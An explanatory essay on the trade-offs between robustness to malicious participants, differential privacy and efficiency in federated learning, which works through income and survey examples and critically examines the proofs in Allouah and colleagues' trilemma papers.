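# Can Machine Learning Be Robust, Private and Efficient at Once? The Trilemma and the Case for Relaxed Threat Models

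## What do robustness, privacy and efficiency mean when many parties train one model?

Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2023) argue in *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* that no machine learning system trained on many people's data can withstand malicious participants, protect each participant's data and run efficiently at scale all at once if its designers assume the strongest possible attackers. This is the robustness–privacy–efficiency trilemma. The three researchers recommend assuming weaker attackers where circumstances allow. All three properties have technical meanings, and "efficiency" has several, so how much of the claim holds depends partly on which meaning is used.

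### One round of federated training

The usual setting is federated learning, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). The text people type on their phones would improve a keyboard's next-word predictions, but it includes passwords and private messages, so collecting it in a data centre is unwise. Federated learning leaves the data on the phones and sends the model to them instead. The same scheme suits hospitals that may not share patient records.

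A model is a list of d numbers, called its parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the data. In each round, the server picks some of the participants at random and sends them the current parameters. Each participant uses its own data to compute a gradient, another list of d numbers that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The participants send their gradients to the server, which averages them, giving more weight to participants with more data. The server then moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction and starts the next round. In FederatedAveraging, a variant that needs less communication, each participant takes several such steps on its own before sending back its model, and the server averages these models.

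A participant's gradient can reveal its data even if the data is never shared. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that, for a simple model whose inputs are word counts, the non-zero entries of one person's gradient show exactly which words that person typed. They also acknowledged that participants must still trust the server to some extent. Nothing in the round checks that a gradient came from real data, or from any data.

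### Robustness

The server only averages, so an average of incomes shows what can go wrong. Suppose 999 people truthfully report incomes that average 40,000 dollars, and one more person falsely reports ten billion. The average jumps to just over ten million.

If one liar among 1,000 participants knows the sum of the others' reports, they can manipulate the average more subtly, setting it to any figure t by reporting 1,000t minus that sum.

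The median, the middle report when all are sorted, is far harder to move. If 100 of the 1,000 people lie and all report ten billion, the median is still an honest report, though it sits about 56% of the way up the 900 honest incomes instead of 50%. For a trimmed mean, the server discards the 100 highest and 100 lowest reports and averages the remaining 800. Such rules are called robust aggregation. For gradients, the server can apply the median or trimmed mean to each of the d parameters separately, or use a rule that operates on whole gradients and gives less weight to those far from the rest in a suspicious direction.

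No rule of this kind makes lying harmless. A careful liar can report a high income just inside the trimming line, while the server throws out honest millionaires along with other liars. The damage liars can still do depends on the corruption fraction η = f/n, where f of the n participants may be malicious, and on heterogeneity G², the average squared distance between each honest participant's gradient and the honest average. A false salary would stand out if everyone earned the same, but it may not in a country with billionaires. Malicious participants must also make up less than half of the total, because otherwise they could pass themselves off as the honest side and the server would have no grounds for choosing. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) therefore assumes f < n/2 throughout.

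Attackers also differ in what they control. In data poisoning, a participant runs the correct software on bad data, such as photographs of stop signs labelled as speed limits. In model poisoning, the participant ignores the training procedure and sends any list of d numbers it likes. A model poisoner can send anything that a poisoned dataset could produce, so a defence against arbitrary messages also covers bad data, but a defence against bad data may not stop arbitrary messages. Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may deviate from the procedure in any way, whether through malice, a crash or a software bug. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues about generals who cannot tell which of them are traitors. "Robustness" can also refer to a different problem, in which someone alters the inputs of a finished model, for example by changing a few pixels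 of a picture so that the model misreads it.

### Privacy

Publishing only totals and averages does not always protect people's privacy. Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* that researchers at the US Census Bureau rebuilt individual records from the published summaries of the 2010 census, and that the Bureau then adopted differential privacy (DP) for later releases.

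DP is a property of a randomised procedure M, which takes a dataset and outputs something: a number, a gradient, a trained model. Call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if they differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under differential privacy, nobody who sees the output can tell with much confidence whether a particular record was in the data, because the output would have been nearly as likely without it. The privacy budget ε sets how close the two likelihoods must be. One record can make an output at most about 11% more likely at ε = 0.1, 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and 22,000 times as likely at ε = 10. Karmitsa and colleagues report that values below 1 are typical for simple statistics, but that people training deep networks often accept 10, which formally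 guarantees very little.

The second number, δ, is a small allowance for failure. It needs to be much smaller than one over the number of records, because a procedure that publishes the whole file of one person chosen at random from 1,000 meets the definition with δ = 0.001.

Simple addition of the privacy budgets for a hundred rounds of training at ε = 0.1 each gives a total of ε = 10. A sharper theorem lowers this to about 5.9 if δ may rise by 0.00001. Further processing of a private output doesn't weaken the guarantee, so a server can safely sort, trim or average messages that are already private.

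The standard way to achieve this is to add random noise. The amount depends on the sensitivity Δ, the largest change that one record can cause in the result. An average of incomes has no finite sensitivity, since one person might earn anything, so the server must first cap the reports. (The equivalent step for gradients is clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set length C down to that length.) With a cap of 200,000 dollars and 1,000 people, changing one report moves the average by at most 200 dollars. The textbook rule for ε below 1 is to add noise from a normal, or Gaussian, distribution with standard deviation Δ·√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, this is 9.7 times Δ, or about 1,900 dollars, which is tolerable on an average of 40,000. The rule needs δ because the ratio between two bell curves, one shifted slightly from the other, grows without limit far out in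 the tails, so no fixed e^ε can bound it for those rare outputs.

That calculation assumes everyone gave the server their true income and trusted it to add the noise, an arrangement called central DP. NIST, the US standards agency, says this model needs the least noise, but its one obvious weakness is that many data collectors do not deserve that trust. Karmitsa and colleagues mention a 2018 flaw in Google+ that exposed the data of 52.5 million users.

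Local DP removes the need for trust by having each participant randomise their message before sending it. An old survey technique does this with coins. Each person asked "Have you ever cheated in an exam?" flips a coin. On heads, they answer truthfully; on tails, they flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. Someone who has cheated says yes with probability 3/4 and someone who hasn't with probability 1/4, so the ratio is 3 and ε is ln 3, about 1.1. No single answer proves whether that person cheated, but the surveyor can still estimate the total. For example, 550 yeses out of 1,000 suggest that about 600 people cheated.

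Local protection greatly reduces accuracy, as the income example shows. Each person's noise must now be enough to hide their report without help from the other 999. One report can vary from 0 to 200,000 dollars, so Δ is 200,000 instead of 200, and each person must add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.9 million dollars. Averaging 1,000 reports cancels much of the noise, but the result is still off by around 61,000 dollars, when the true average is 40,000. The typical error has grown by a factor of √1,000, about 32, and the squared error by a factor of 1,000, which is n.

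The same factor appears in the general theory. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, set out the best achievable squared error for d parameters and n participants, all of them honest:

| Who adds the noise | Order of the squared error | n = 1,000, d = 1, ε = 1 | n = 1,000, d = 431,080, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted server (central DP) | d/(n²ε²) | 0.000001 | 0.43 |
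| Each participant (local DP) | d/(nε²) | 0.001 | 431 |

These orders leave out constants and logarithms, and errors are measured in units of the squared clipping length. The larger d is the size of the small image-recognition network that the three used in their experiments. Since no clipped gradient is longer than 1, a server that ignored every message and always output zero would have a squared error of at most 1. A single private average of that many parameters under local DP, with only 1,000 participants, has a larger error than this. These are the best achievable rates, so better-designed noise would not solve the problem.

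Experiments support this. With 100 participants, no attackers and a very loose ε between 26 and 40, ordinary federated training under central DP reached 83% accuracy on images of handwritten digits and 72% on images of clothing. Under local DP it struggled to pass 30%, where guessing would score 10%. Several schemes require a level of trust between these two, for example by using an intermediary that shuffles messages or secrets that participants share in pairs.

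The privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. OpenDP's *The Local Model*, from an open-source project on DP, uses taxi journeys as an example. Protecting each journey keeps secret whether a given trip took place, but it may still reveal roughly how often someone travels. Protecting the person hides whether they took any taxi at all. In federated learning, item-level DP protects one photograph or sentence, while user-level DP protects everything a participant contributes. Item-level protection needs much less noise. If each participant holds m records, changing one record shifts that participant's average by only about 1/m as much as changing all of them, and the squared error falls by a factor of m². With 100 records each, that is a factor of 10,000, so a quoted ε is hard to interpret without knowing which level it refers to.

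### Three kinds of efficiency

The first kind is computation, meaning the number of operations the participants and the server must perform in each round, including any for encryption. A plain average takes very little computation. Some robust rules take far more, and so does working on encrypted numbers.

Communication is the second limit, and on phones it is usually the tighter one. McMahan and colleagues assumed upload speeds of 1 megabyte per second or less, from devices that take part only when they are charging and on unmetered wi-fi. One of their test networks had 1.66 million parameters, so at four bytes each, an update takes nearly seven seconds to upload at 1 megabyte per second. For a language model with seven billion parameters, it would take almost eight hours every round, unless the participant compressed the update or trained only a small part of the model. Their FederatedAveraging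 algorithm had devices do more computation in each round, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

The third kind of efficiency is statistical, meaning how many samples or participants the system needs to reach a given quality. In private averaging, if the model becomes 100 times larger while ε and the error stay fixed, central DP needs 10 times as many participants, because its error falls as 1/n² with n participants, and local DP needs 100 times as many.

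Statistical efficiency is measured by the number of participants needed to reach a given error, which comes from solving the error formula for that number. A theorem about error is therefore also a theorem about the number of participants, but it implies nothing about computing time. A claim that privacy and robustness reduce "efficiency" could refer to either statistical or computational efficiency.

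### Error, and what "worst-case" assumes

A trade-off between robustness, privacy and efficiency makes sense only alongside a fourth quantity, the error. A server that ignores every message and always answers zero is perfectly private, cannot be influenced by malicious participants, and needs no computation or communication, but its answers are worthless. Every proved result in this area is about how small the error can be when the other requirements hold.

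For an average, the error is the expected squared distance E‖μ̂ − μ‖² between the server's estimate μ̂ and the true average μ. For training, it is the excess loss, meaning how much worse the final model does than the best possible model. When malicious participants are present, both definitions count only honest participants, so "the right answer" in the income example is the average over those who told the truth. Allouah and colleagues call an algorithm (f, ϱ)-robust if its expected excess loss over the honest participants' data is at most ϱ, whatever f malicious participants do. A smaller ϱ therefore means a more robust algorithm. Experimenters more often report accuracy on test images, which is related to excess loss, but the theorems don't bound it.

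In this literature, "worst-case" combines two assumptions. For robustness, up to f participants are malicious, and nobody knows which ones. They may collude and send anything they like in every round. For privacy, participants trust nobody with their data. The server sees every message, malicious participants may tell it whatever they know, and the DP guarantee must hold against unlimited computing power and any outside information. The server is still assumed to be honest-but-curious, meaning that it tries to learn private data but follows the protocol. A server that tampered with the model could ruin it on its own, whatever the aggregation rule.

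Each assumption is demanding by itself, and they interfere with each other because they apply to the same messages. In the income example under local DP, every honest report carries noise of about 1.9 million dollars. If 100 people each add 2 million dollars to their reports, the plain average rises by 200,000 dollars, five times the true figure. Trimming the 100 highest and 100 lowest reports would catch only about a third of the false ones, since the rest look like honest reports with large noise. Allouah and colleagues proved that some additional error of this kind is unavoidable, beyond what privacy and robustness each add separately.

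## What exactly does the trilemma claim?

In the current version of their position paper, Allouah and colleagues write that a system facing worst-case attackers "cannot simultaneously satisfy" the three requirements. They attribute the conflict to the worst-case assumptions, which they consider excessive for many applications, and doubt that better algorithms would help. They advise designers to choose a compromise that suits the application and to report openly how the system performs on all three requirements.

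Elsewhere in the paper, the claim is weaker than "cannot". Strengthening one property "often" weakens the other two, and each of the four deployments the paper discusses pursues at most two of the three. Some of this looseness goes back to the earlier work it builds on.

### The 2021 conjecture

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, asked whether the standard tools for privacy and robustness work together. Honest participants add noise to their gradients, and the server combines the noisy gradients with a robust rule. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is the training loop described above, with each gradient computed on a random batch of records.)

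The trilemma's definition of robustness comes from *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017). An aggregation rule is robust if, whatever f participants send, its expected output stays within a fixed angle of the true gradient, less than 90 degrees, and its size stays bounded. Each step then still goes downhill on average. Researchers can't check this directly, because it depends on what the attackers send, so they check a condition that guarantees it. The typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one, divided by the length of the true gradient, must stay below a constant that depends on the rule and on the fraction of corrupted participants.

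Privacy noise pushes that ratio up. If a participant averages gradients over a batch of B records and adds noise to each of the d parameters, the length of the noise grows as √d/(Bε), while the true gradient can be no longer than the clipping length. One of the most tolerant rules is minimum diameter averaging, in which the server averages the n − f gradients that lie closest together. For this rule, the condition can hold throughout training only if

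f/n ≤ cB / (8√d + cB), where c = ε/√ln(1.25/δ).

So either the batch grows in proportion to √d, or the tolerable share of malicious participants shrinks towards zero as models get larger. Guerraoui and colleagues give the example of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with 25.6 million parameters, which they say would need a batch of more than 5,000 records. That figure leaves out the inequality's constants. With the constants included, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.000001 for each step, and 10% of participants malicious, the required batch is about 34,000 records per participant per step.

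Guerraoui and colleagues trained a model with only 69 parameters to recognise phishing websites. In the attacks, five of the 11 participants were malicious. Batches of 10 were enough when there was neither noise nor attack. With batches of 50, training survived the attack alone and the noise alone, but the two together did noticeable damage. With batches of 500, it survived both together. They commented that the incompatibility "is not about an impossibility in the strict sense of the term", although their abstract calls the combination impractical.

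The argument's weak point is that the ratio condition is sufficient but had not been shown to be necessary, so a rule could fail the test and still work. Later that year, the same group proved in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) that no aggregation rule passes the test, however small the privacy noise. As training approaches a minimum, the true gradient shrinks to zero but the noise doesn't, so the ratio eventually exceeds any constant. They therefore required the condition only where the true gradient is longer than some threshold. Under this weaker requirement, training gets close to a minimum and stops improving there. Larger batches and a better choice of rule bring it closer, and with careful tuning they reached what they called reasonable accuracy on images of digits and clothing.

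The 2023 theorem paper describes the 2021 result as a conjecture and its criterion as restrictive. Allouah and colleagues replaced it with a criterion that suits privacy noise better. The old criterion adds up the spread of the honest gradients over all d parameters, while the new one measures only the spread in the direction where it is greatest. Noise with variance s² on every parameter has total variance ds², but its variance in any one direction is only s². With a finite number n of participants, the largest observed spread is bigger, roughly s²(1 + d/n), but still far below ds² when n is large.

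With this criterion and a rule designed for it, the extra error from demanding privacy and robustness together no longer grows with the size of the model. Privacy alone still adds more error for larger models. The theorem confirmed that the two requirements conflict, but it did not support the 2021 explanation of how.

### Accuracy as the third corner

In a parallel argument, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) argued in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* that large models trained on text and images from the public cannot be highly accurate while also protecting privacy and resisting poisoned data. They estimated that all the books in the world hold about 10¹³ words, and many of those books are unreliable, whereas a billion people writing 300 words a day produce 10¹⁵ words in a decade. A developer who wants accuracy will be tempted to use the larger source, which contains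 both private messages and the output of fake accounts.

This data is hard to secure for two further reasons. The most accurate models have very many parameters and memorise much of their training data. Honest people also differ. They will complete "the greatest of all time tennis player is" with different names, so a malicious contributor with a strange answer is hard to tell from an honest one with an unusual opinion.

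El-Mhamdi and colleagues then surveyed proven limits on estimating an average privately or robustly. They reasoned that training a large model is very unlikely to be easier than estimating an average. This is a judgement rather than a theorem, but it is plausible because gradient descent estimates an average gradient at every step. We cannot tell from such a general argument how much accuracy a particular model would lose.

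In the earlier work, the three corners are accuracy, privacy and robustness, as in the 2023 theorem, where accuracy is called "utility". The position paper presents efficiency as its addition to that work and makes it the third corner, which leaves accuracy without a corner of its own.

### From "Pick Two" to "Balancing"

Versions of the position paper from 2023–24 used the slogan "Pick Two", and the text with the present title dates from 2025. In the earlier text, Allouah and colleagues were mainly concerned with computing time, and they based their argument on the privacy tools then available. Differential privacy takes little computation, but it reduces accuracy when combined with robust aggregation. The alternative was homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with data it cannot read. They cited a system that averaged encrypted updates from nine participants in 1.1 seconds,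 with a loss of about 1% in accuracy. Another system, with a smaller model, took more than two minutes to compute a robust rule on encrypted updates. In the paper's own test, a robust median took 0.0002 seconds on unencrypted updates.

"Pick two" is a fair summary of those timings. They measure what particular tools could do at the time, so the authors wrote of "great challenges" for designers. In 2025 the authors broadened efficiency to include communication and the number of samples, added the deployments, and attributed the conflict to "structural limitations". This stronger diagnosis needs a different kind of evidence. Both texts recommend considering weaker attackers.

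The earlier text has the footer of a manuscript submitted to the computing society ACM, and the 2025 text names no journal or conference. Recent work has engaged more with the 2023 theorem than with the position paper. For instance, *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) qualifies the theorem and does not cite the position paper.

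### Three claims under one name

Suppose 50 hospitals want to train a diagnostic model together. Five of them may be malicious, the privacy budget is ε = 1, and each training round must finish within a minute. Telling these hospitals that they face a trilemma might mean any of three things.

- **Pick two.** No algorithm meets all of their requirements, so they must give one up.
- **A frontier.** They can have some of everything, but tolerating ten malicious hospitals instead of five, or lowering ε, raises the smallest error they can achieve.
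- **No fast algorithm.** An algorithm with an acceptable error exists, but none will ever finish within the minute.

None of these implies another. A frontier may include points that the hospitals find acceptable, in which case they need not give anything up. A requirement can also become impossible without a gradual trade-off leading up to it. For example, a robust algorithm can exist when just under half of the participants are malicious, but not when half are. And even if achieving the best possible error takes centuries of computation, achieving a slightly worse error may take seconds.

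| Claim | What would establish it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Pick two | Agreed thresholds for each property and for error, and a proof that no algorithm meets them all | One system that meets them |
| A frontier | A lower bound on error that rises as the other requirements tighten, with algorithms that reach it | An algorithm that satisfies a tighter requirement with no increase in error or cost |
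| No fast algorithm | A proof that any fast algorithm would also solve some problem believed to be hard | One fast algorithm |

The difference matters in practice because the proved bound does not rule out some very large systems. For local DP with malicious participants, the smallest possible error is of the order η/ε² + d/(nε²) + ηG². If 100 million phones, 100,000 of them (0.1%) malicious, train a model with 431,080 parameters under a strict privacy budget of ε = 1, the three terms are 0.001, 0.0043 and at most 0.001, in units of the squared clipping length. Even if the omitted constants and logarithms multiplied the total by ten, the error would be about 0.06, compared with up to 1 for a server that always answers zero, so on error alone the system could tolerate these attackers.

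The obstacle is computing time. The known rules that come near this error take time that grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of parameters. The trilemma holds for such a system unless a faster rule exists, and finding one would not change the error bound.

### What a formal statement would look like

All three claims can be written in terms of one object. Fix a task (say, averaging vectors of d numbers held by n participants with heterogeneity G²) and a threat model T. Let A(T) be the set of all combinations

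(α, ε, δ, η, c, b)

for which some algorithm has error at most α even when a fraction η of participants is malicious, satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, uses at most c computing operations, and has each participant send at most b bits. Here T specifies what malicious participants can do and know, and whom the honest ones trust. The same T must apply to every entry, otherwise a designer could claim robustness against one attacker and privacy against another.

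"Pick two" means that a combination lies outside A(T), but loosening any one of the three properties brings it inside. The frontier is the boundary of A(T). "No fast algorithm" means that some combinations are in A(T) when c is unlimited but not when c is practical.

Under this definition, relaxing the threat model T can enlarge the set but never shrink it, because an algorithm that works against a strong attacker also works against a weaker one. The position paper's advice amounts to a claim that the set grows enough to include combinations people want. How much it grows has to be worked out separately for each relaxation.

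Allouah and colleagues do not define such a set. They call for a research agenda to formalise the trilemma, and meanwhile offer a diagram and two theorems. The diagram is a triangle with one property at each corner and a dot for each of the four deployments, which they place by judgement. This format builds in the conclusion, because a dot that moves towards one corner must move away from at least one of the others. The triangle therefore has no place for a system that does well on all three properties, or badly on all three.

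Their first theorem, the lower bound used for the phones above, covers error, privacy and robustness but sets no limit on computation or communication. The position paper's thesis is about user-level privacy, whereas the 2023 theorem is about privacy for a single record among the m that each participant holds. The two kinds of privacy are the same when m = 1, the case the position paper states.

The claim about computation comes without a theorem. The evidence offered is the running times of two aggregation rules: SMEA, from 2023, which takes time exponential in the number of malicious participants, and CAF, from 2025, whose running time grows only in proportion to that number but still with d³. A known algorithm can show that a point lies inside A(T), but not that a point requiring less computation lies outside it. CAF itself requires less computation than SMEA and appeared two years later.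 This is hard to reconcile with the statement that the tension does not arise from "algorithmic shortcomings".

### Privacy and communication

The second theorem, in an appendix, leaves out malicious participants and limits communication instead. If each of n participants sends at most b bits, with b at most of the order of d, and the messages satisfy local DP, then the error is at least of the order

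d / (n · min(ε², b)).

Because the denominator takes a minimum, only the tighter of the two limits affects the bound. At ε = 1, the bound is the same for a participant who sends one bit as for one who sends a million, because the privacy requirement alone makes the error as large as one-bit messages would. At ε = 10, the limit on bits matters only below about 100 bits, whereas an uncompressed update for the 431,080-parameter model has nearly 14 million. Unlike privacy and robustness in the first theorem, privacy and communication limits therefore do not compound each other here. A participant who already adds heavy noise loses little by also compressing the message, provided the compression is well designed.

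Allouah and colleagues credit this bound to a 2017 paper by Suresh and colleagues on averaging with limited communication. This is probably a mistake, because the 2017 paper studies compression without a privacy requirement. The joint dependence on ε and b is better credited to Chen, Kairouz and Özgür's 2020 paper, *Breaking the Communication-Privacy-Accuracy Trilemma*. The position paper does cite it for a stronger bound when ε is at least 1 and for an algorithm that matches that bound. The result is evidence against a three-way conflict, because strong privacy and short messages are compatible in well-designed algorithms.

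### Which error?

The entry α also needs a definition. The 2023 theorem concerns the loss on the data that honest participants hold. Users of a model care about its loss on data it has never seen, which is the training loss plus a gap called the generalisation error. Boudou and colleagues found that the amount of noise participants add determines whether the conflict between privacy and robustness extends to this gap.

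Their attackers spend the early rounds watching honest messages to work out whether one particular record is in the data. They then send updates that depend on the answer. With light noise, they can usually tell, and more noise gives their false updates more room to pass as honest ones, so the gap widens in proportion to the noise. With heavy noise they can no longer detect the record, and the gap shrinks towards zero. In experiments with seven participants, one of them malicious, the gap did first rise and then fall on synthetic data and on images of handwritten digits. (They used only seven because SMEA becomes too slow with more.)

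Heavy noise is a poor solution, however. A model that has learned nothing does equally badly on old and new data, so its generalisation error is zero but its training loss is very high. Boudou and colleagues add that practical privacy budgets usually fall in the range where more noise widens the gap. They too recommend relaxing the threat model, either with cryptography that limits how participants can misbehave or by letting honest participants share secret random numbers.

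## What has been proved about local privacy and malicious participants together?

The conflict is easiest to see in a survey with one yes-or-no question. Suppose a million people take part under local DP with ε = 0.1. Each person's phone reports the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), about 52.5%, and the opposite answer otherwise. This is called randomised response, and the coin survey is the version with ε = ln 3. At ε = 0.1 the reports hardly depend on the answers, so even if everyone's true answer is yes, only about 525,000 of the million reports are yes.

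The surveyor therefore has to magnify a small excess over one half. With yes coded as +1 and no as −1, the surveyor averages the reports and multiplies the result by

(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1),

which is 2 for the coins and about 20 at ε = 0.1.

Suppose that opinion is evenly split and that 1% of the participants, 10,000 people, ignore the procedure and report yes. The other 990,000 reports divide about evenly, so the average report is about 0.01. The surveyor multiplies this by 20 to get 0.2 and concludes that 60% of people would answer yes. Privacy noise alone would typically have moved the estimate about one percentage point from the true 50%. If 5% of participants always reported yes, the surveyor would conclude that everybody would answer yes.

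People can lie in any survey, but if those 10,000 had lied only about their opinions and let their phones add the noise, they would have moved the result by half a percentage point instead of ten. Skipping the noise lets them do 20 times as much damage because the surveyor scales up their reports along with everyone else's. Trimming outliers doesn't help because every report is a yes or a no, so none stands out.

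### Why a better survey design does not help

In *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) proved in two steps that every local protocol that questions each participant once has this weakness.

The first step is to show that any ε-private way of reporting a yes-or-no answer is equivalent to running randomised response and then processing its output without looking at the true answer again. An attack on randomised response therefore works against every other such method.

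The second step compares two situations. In one, opinion is evenly split and 10,000 liars report yes. In the other, nobody lies and 60% of people would truthfully answer yes. Either way, the server receives about 505,000 yeses and 495,000 noes, with random fluctuations of about 500. The server cannot tell from the reports which situation it is in, so its answer must be wrong by at least five percentage points in one of them.

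In general, if a fraction η of participants is malicious, no such protocol can guarantee an error much smaller than η/ε + 1/(ε√n). The second term is the usual error from local privacy and shrinks as more people take part, but the first does not. Cheu and colleagues also showed that randomised response achieves this limit, because malicious participants can shift its estimate by at most 2η times the magnifying factor. The breakdown point, meaning the share of malicious participants beyond which no protocol learns anything useful, is therefore roughly proportional to ε.

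### Longer lists and shorter messages

Liars gain more influence when the question has more possible answers. Suppose a keyboard company wants to know how often people type each of k words, and each person reports one word. The errors that liars cause in the estimated frequencies, summed over all the words, can reach about √k · η/ε.

To do this, the attackers pick half of the dictionary at random and make the server believe that people favour that half. A private report about one of k words reveals very little about whether the word is in a randomly chosen half. On that question, the report is about √k times more private than its nominal ε. The server therefore has to magnify the reports by that much more, which makes the attack on the yes-or-no survey √k times stronger. With 10,000 words and ε = 1, the breakdown point is around 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

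Poor designs are much worse than this. If each phone sends one noisy bit for every word in the dictionary, liars can shift the table by about kη/ε, which is 100 times more than necessary for 10,000 words. Some of the vulnerable protocols are as accurate as the best ones when nobody attacks, so honest participants would notice no difference. In the protocols that Cheu and colleagues recommend, each person sends a single bit, which limits how much a liar can shift the table.

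The attackers in these proofs choose their false messages without seeing anyone else's. Acharya, Sun and Zhang (2021), in *Robust Testing and Estimation under Manipulation Attacks*, considered a stronger attacker, who reads every honest message before deciding whom to corrupt and what to send. The limit for frequency tables stayed at √k · η/ε, apart from a logarithmic factor. They count how many messages an attacker would have to change to make one population's reports look like another's. If that number is at most half the number of messages the attacker controls, the server cannot reliably tell the two populations apart. Under local privacy, very different populations send similar messages, so a few changes are enough.

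Acharya and colleagues applied the same count to short messages with no privacy requirement. If each participant may send only b bits about a choice among k words, the damage from a fraction η of liars rises from η to about η√(k/2^b). For 10,000 words and one-bit messages, the damage grows by a factor of 71. Limiting communication can therefore weaken robustness even without a privacy requirement, which is a proved conflict between efficiency and robustness. The communication limit seems to add little further damage once strong local privacy is in place, since the best private protocols already use one-bit messages.

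For training, the relevant case is a gradient that the participant has clipped to a fixed length. Here Cheu and colleagues found no extra factor for the number of parameters. Liars can shift the average of clipped vectors by about η/ε, whatever their dimension d. Squaring this and adding the ordinary cost of local privacy gives the best achievable squared error for one private average, up to logarithms:

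d/(nε²) + η²/ε².

### The 2023 theorem and its three cases

Training differs from a survey in two ways. The server questions each participant in many rounds, and a participant usually holds more than one record. Allouah and colleagues set out to cover both in their 2023 theorem. With m records per participant, and item-level privacy for each record, the theorem gives the excess loss over the honest participants' data as at least of the order

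d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G².

The three terms come from privacy alone, the interaction between privacy and robustness, and robustness alone. Each has its own proof, based on the task of estimating an average.

The first term comes from privacy alone. If all n participants hold identical copies of one dataset, the algorithm estimates the average of that dataset by querying it n times. The privacy losses partly cancel, so the total budget is about √n · ε, up to a logarithm, instead of nε. Thomas Steinke and Jonathan Ullman had already proved in 2016 that an estimate from one dataset of m records with budget ε′ must have a squared error of at least about d/(ε′²m²). Substituting √n · ε for ε′ gives this term.

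Robustness alone reduces accuracy because the server can't tell whether an unusual participant is lying or honest. Suppose nine of ten participants report +1, one reports −1, and one of the ten is malicious. If the malicious participant is the one reporting −1, the honest average is 1. If it is one of the other nine, the honest average is 7/9. The server sees the same messages in both cases, so its answer must be off by at least 1/9 in one of them. Allouah and colleagues scale up this example to get the G² term.

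### The case that couples privacy and robustness

The interaction term matters most for the trilemma because it is supposed to represent the added penalty for imposing both requirements at once. Suppose that f = 100 of n = 1,000 participants are malicious. One participant holds a private dataset of m records, each +1 or −1. Of the others, 899 hold only +1s and 100 hold only −1s. The malicious participants may be the 100 with only −1s or 100 of the 899 with only +1s. The holder of the private dataset is honest in both scenarios.

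Allouah and colleagues argue that an algorithm that is accurate in both scenarios must also end up close to the private dataset's average. If the algorithm's squared error is ρ, its squared distance from that average should be at most a constant times (n − f)/(f + 1) · ρ (the fraction is about nine here). But the server gets information about the private dataset only through an (ε, δ)-private channel, so by Steinke and Ullman's bound it cannot estimate that average with a squared error much below 1/(ε²m²). So ρ is at least about (f + 1)/(n − f) · 1/(ε²m²), which is the interaction term. Intuitively, a robust server cannot ignore small groups, but privacy limits what it can learn about their data.

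This argument has a gap, though, because a server can be accurate in both scenarios without learning anything about the private dataset. The honest average is almost exactly 1 in the first scenario and about 0.78 in the second, whatever the private dataset contains. A server that always answered 0.89 would be off by about 0.11 in both, a squared error of 0.012. If the private dataset consisted entirely of −1s, that answer would be 1.89 away from the dataset's average.

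The same problem shows up in the algebra. The inequality that should keep the output close to the private average allows a squared distance of 4 or more, but the squared distance between two numbers between −1 and 1 is never more than 4. To remove the 4, Allouah and colleagues use the robustness bound, by which ρ is at least f/(16(n − 2f)) when G = 1, or 0.0078 in the example. But they also assume that ρ is at most (f + 1)/(100(n − f)), which is 0.0011. No algorithm can meet both conditions, and the same conflict occurs for every f of 1 or more. As printed, the theorem therefore covers no algorithm that faces malicious participants. Removing the upper limit on ρ would not establish the interaction term, because the argument would then give a term no larger than the one for robustness.

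The proofs for privacy alone and robustness alone do not depend on this step. The general conclusion that the two requirements interfere does not depend on it either, because Cheu and colleagues proved that independently.

### One record per participant

The conditions on the privacy budget are also narrow. The theorem requires ε to be at most 1/(4√(2n ln(m + 1))), which is about 0.002 for 1,000 participants holding 1,000 records each. Budgets used in practice are hundreds of times larger. A lower bound for a small ε does not apply to a larger one, because looser privacy permits algorithms that the stricter setting forbids. Allouah and colleagues say that they need these conditions only to use Steinke and Ullman's result, and that an older technique would remove them but give a slightly weaker bound.

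The condition on δ is that, for some γ between 0 and 1,

2^(−m^(1−γ)) ≤ nδ ≤ 1/(8m^(1+γ)).

With one record per participant, this becomes 1/2 ≤ nδ ≤ 1/8, which is impossible. The range first opens at six records.

This matters because Allouah and colleagues restate the theorem for m = 1 in their position paper without its conditions, so support for the restated bound has to come from other work. John Duchi, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright proved the privacy term in 2013. The robustness term needs no condition on m. The available proofs for the interaction are by Cheu and colleagues and by Acharya and colleagues, and they cover protocols in which each participant is questioned once.

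None of these papers gives a sound proof of an interaction term for protocols that query participants repeatedly, as training does. Repetition probably doesn't make malicious participants harmless, because the total privacy budget is the same and the server still has to amplify weak signals, but this is a conjecture.

### Why the exponent on η differs

Cheu and colleagues' attack shifts the estimate by about η/ε, which causes a squared error of order η²/ε². The interaction term in the 2023 theorem is η/ε² when m = 1, which is 1,000 times larger at η = 0.001.

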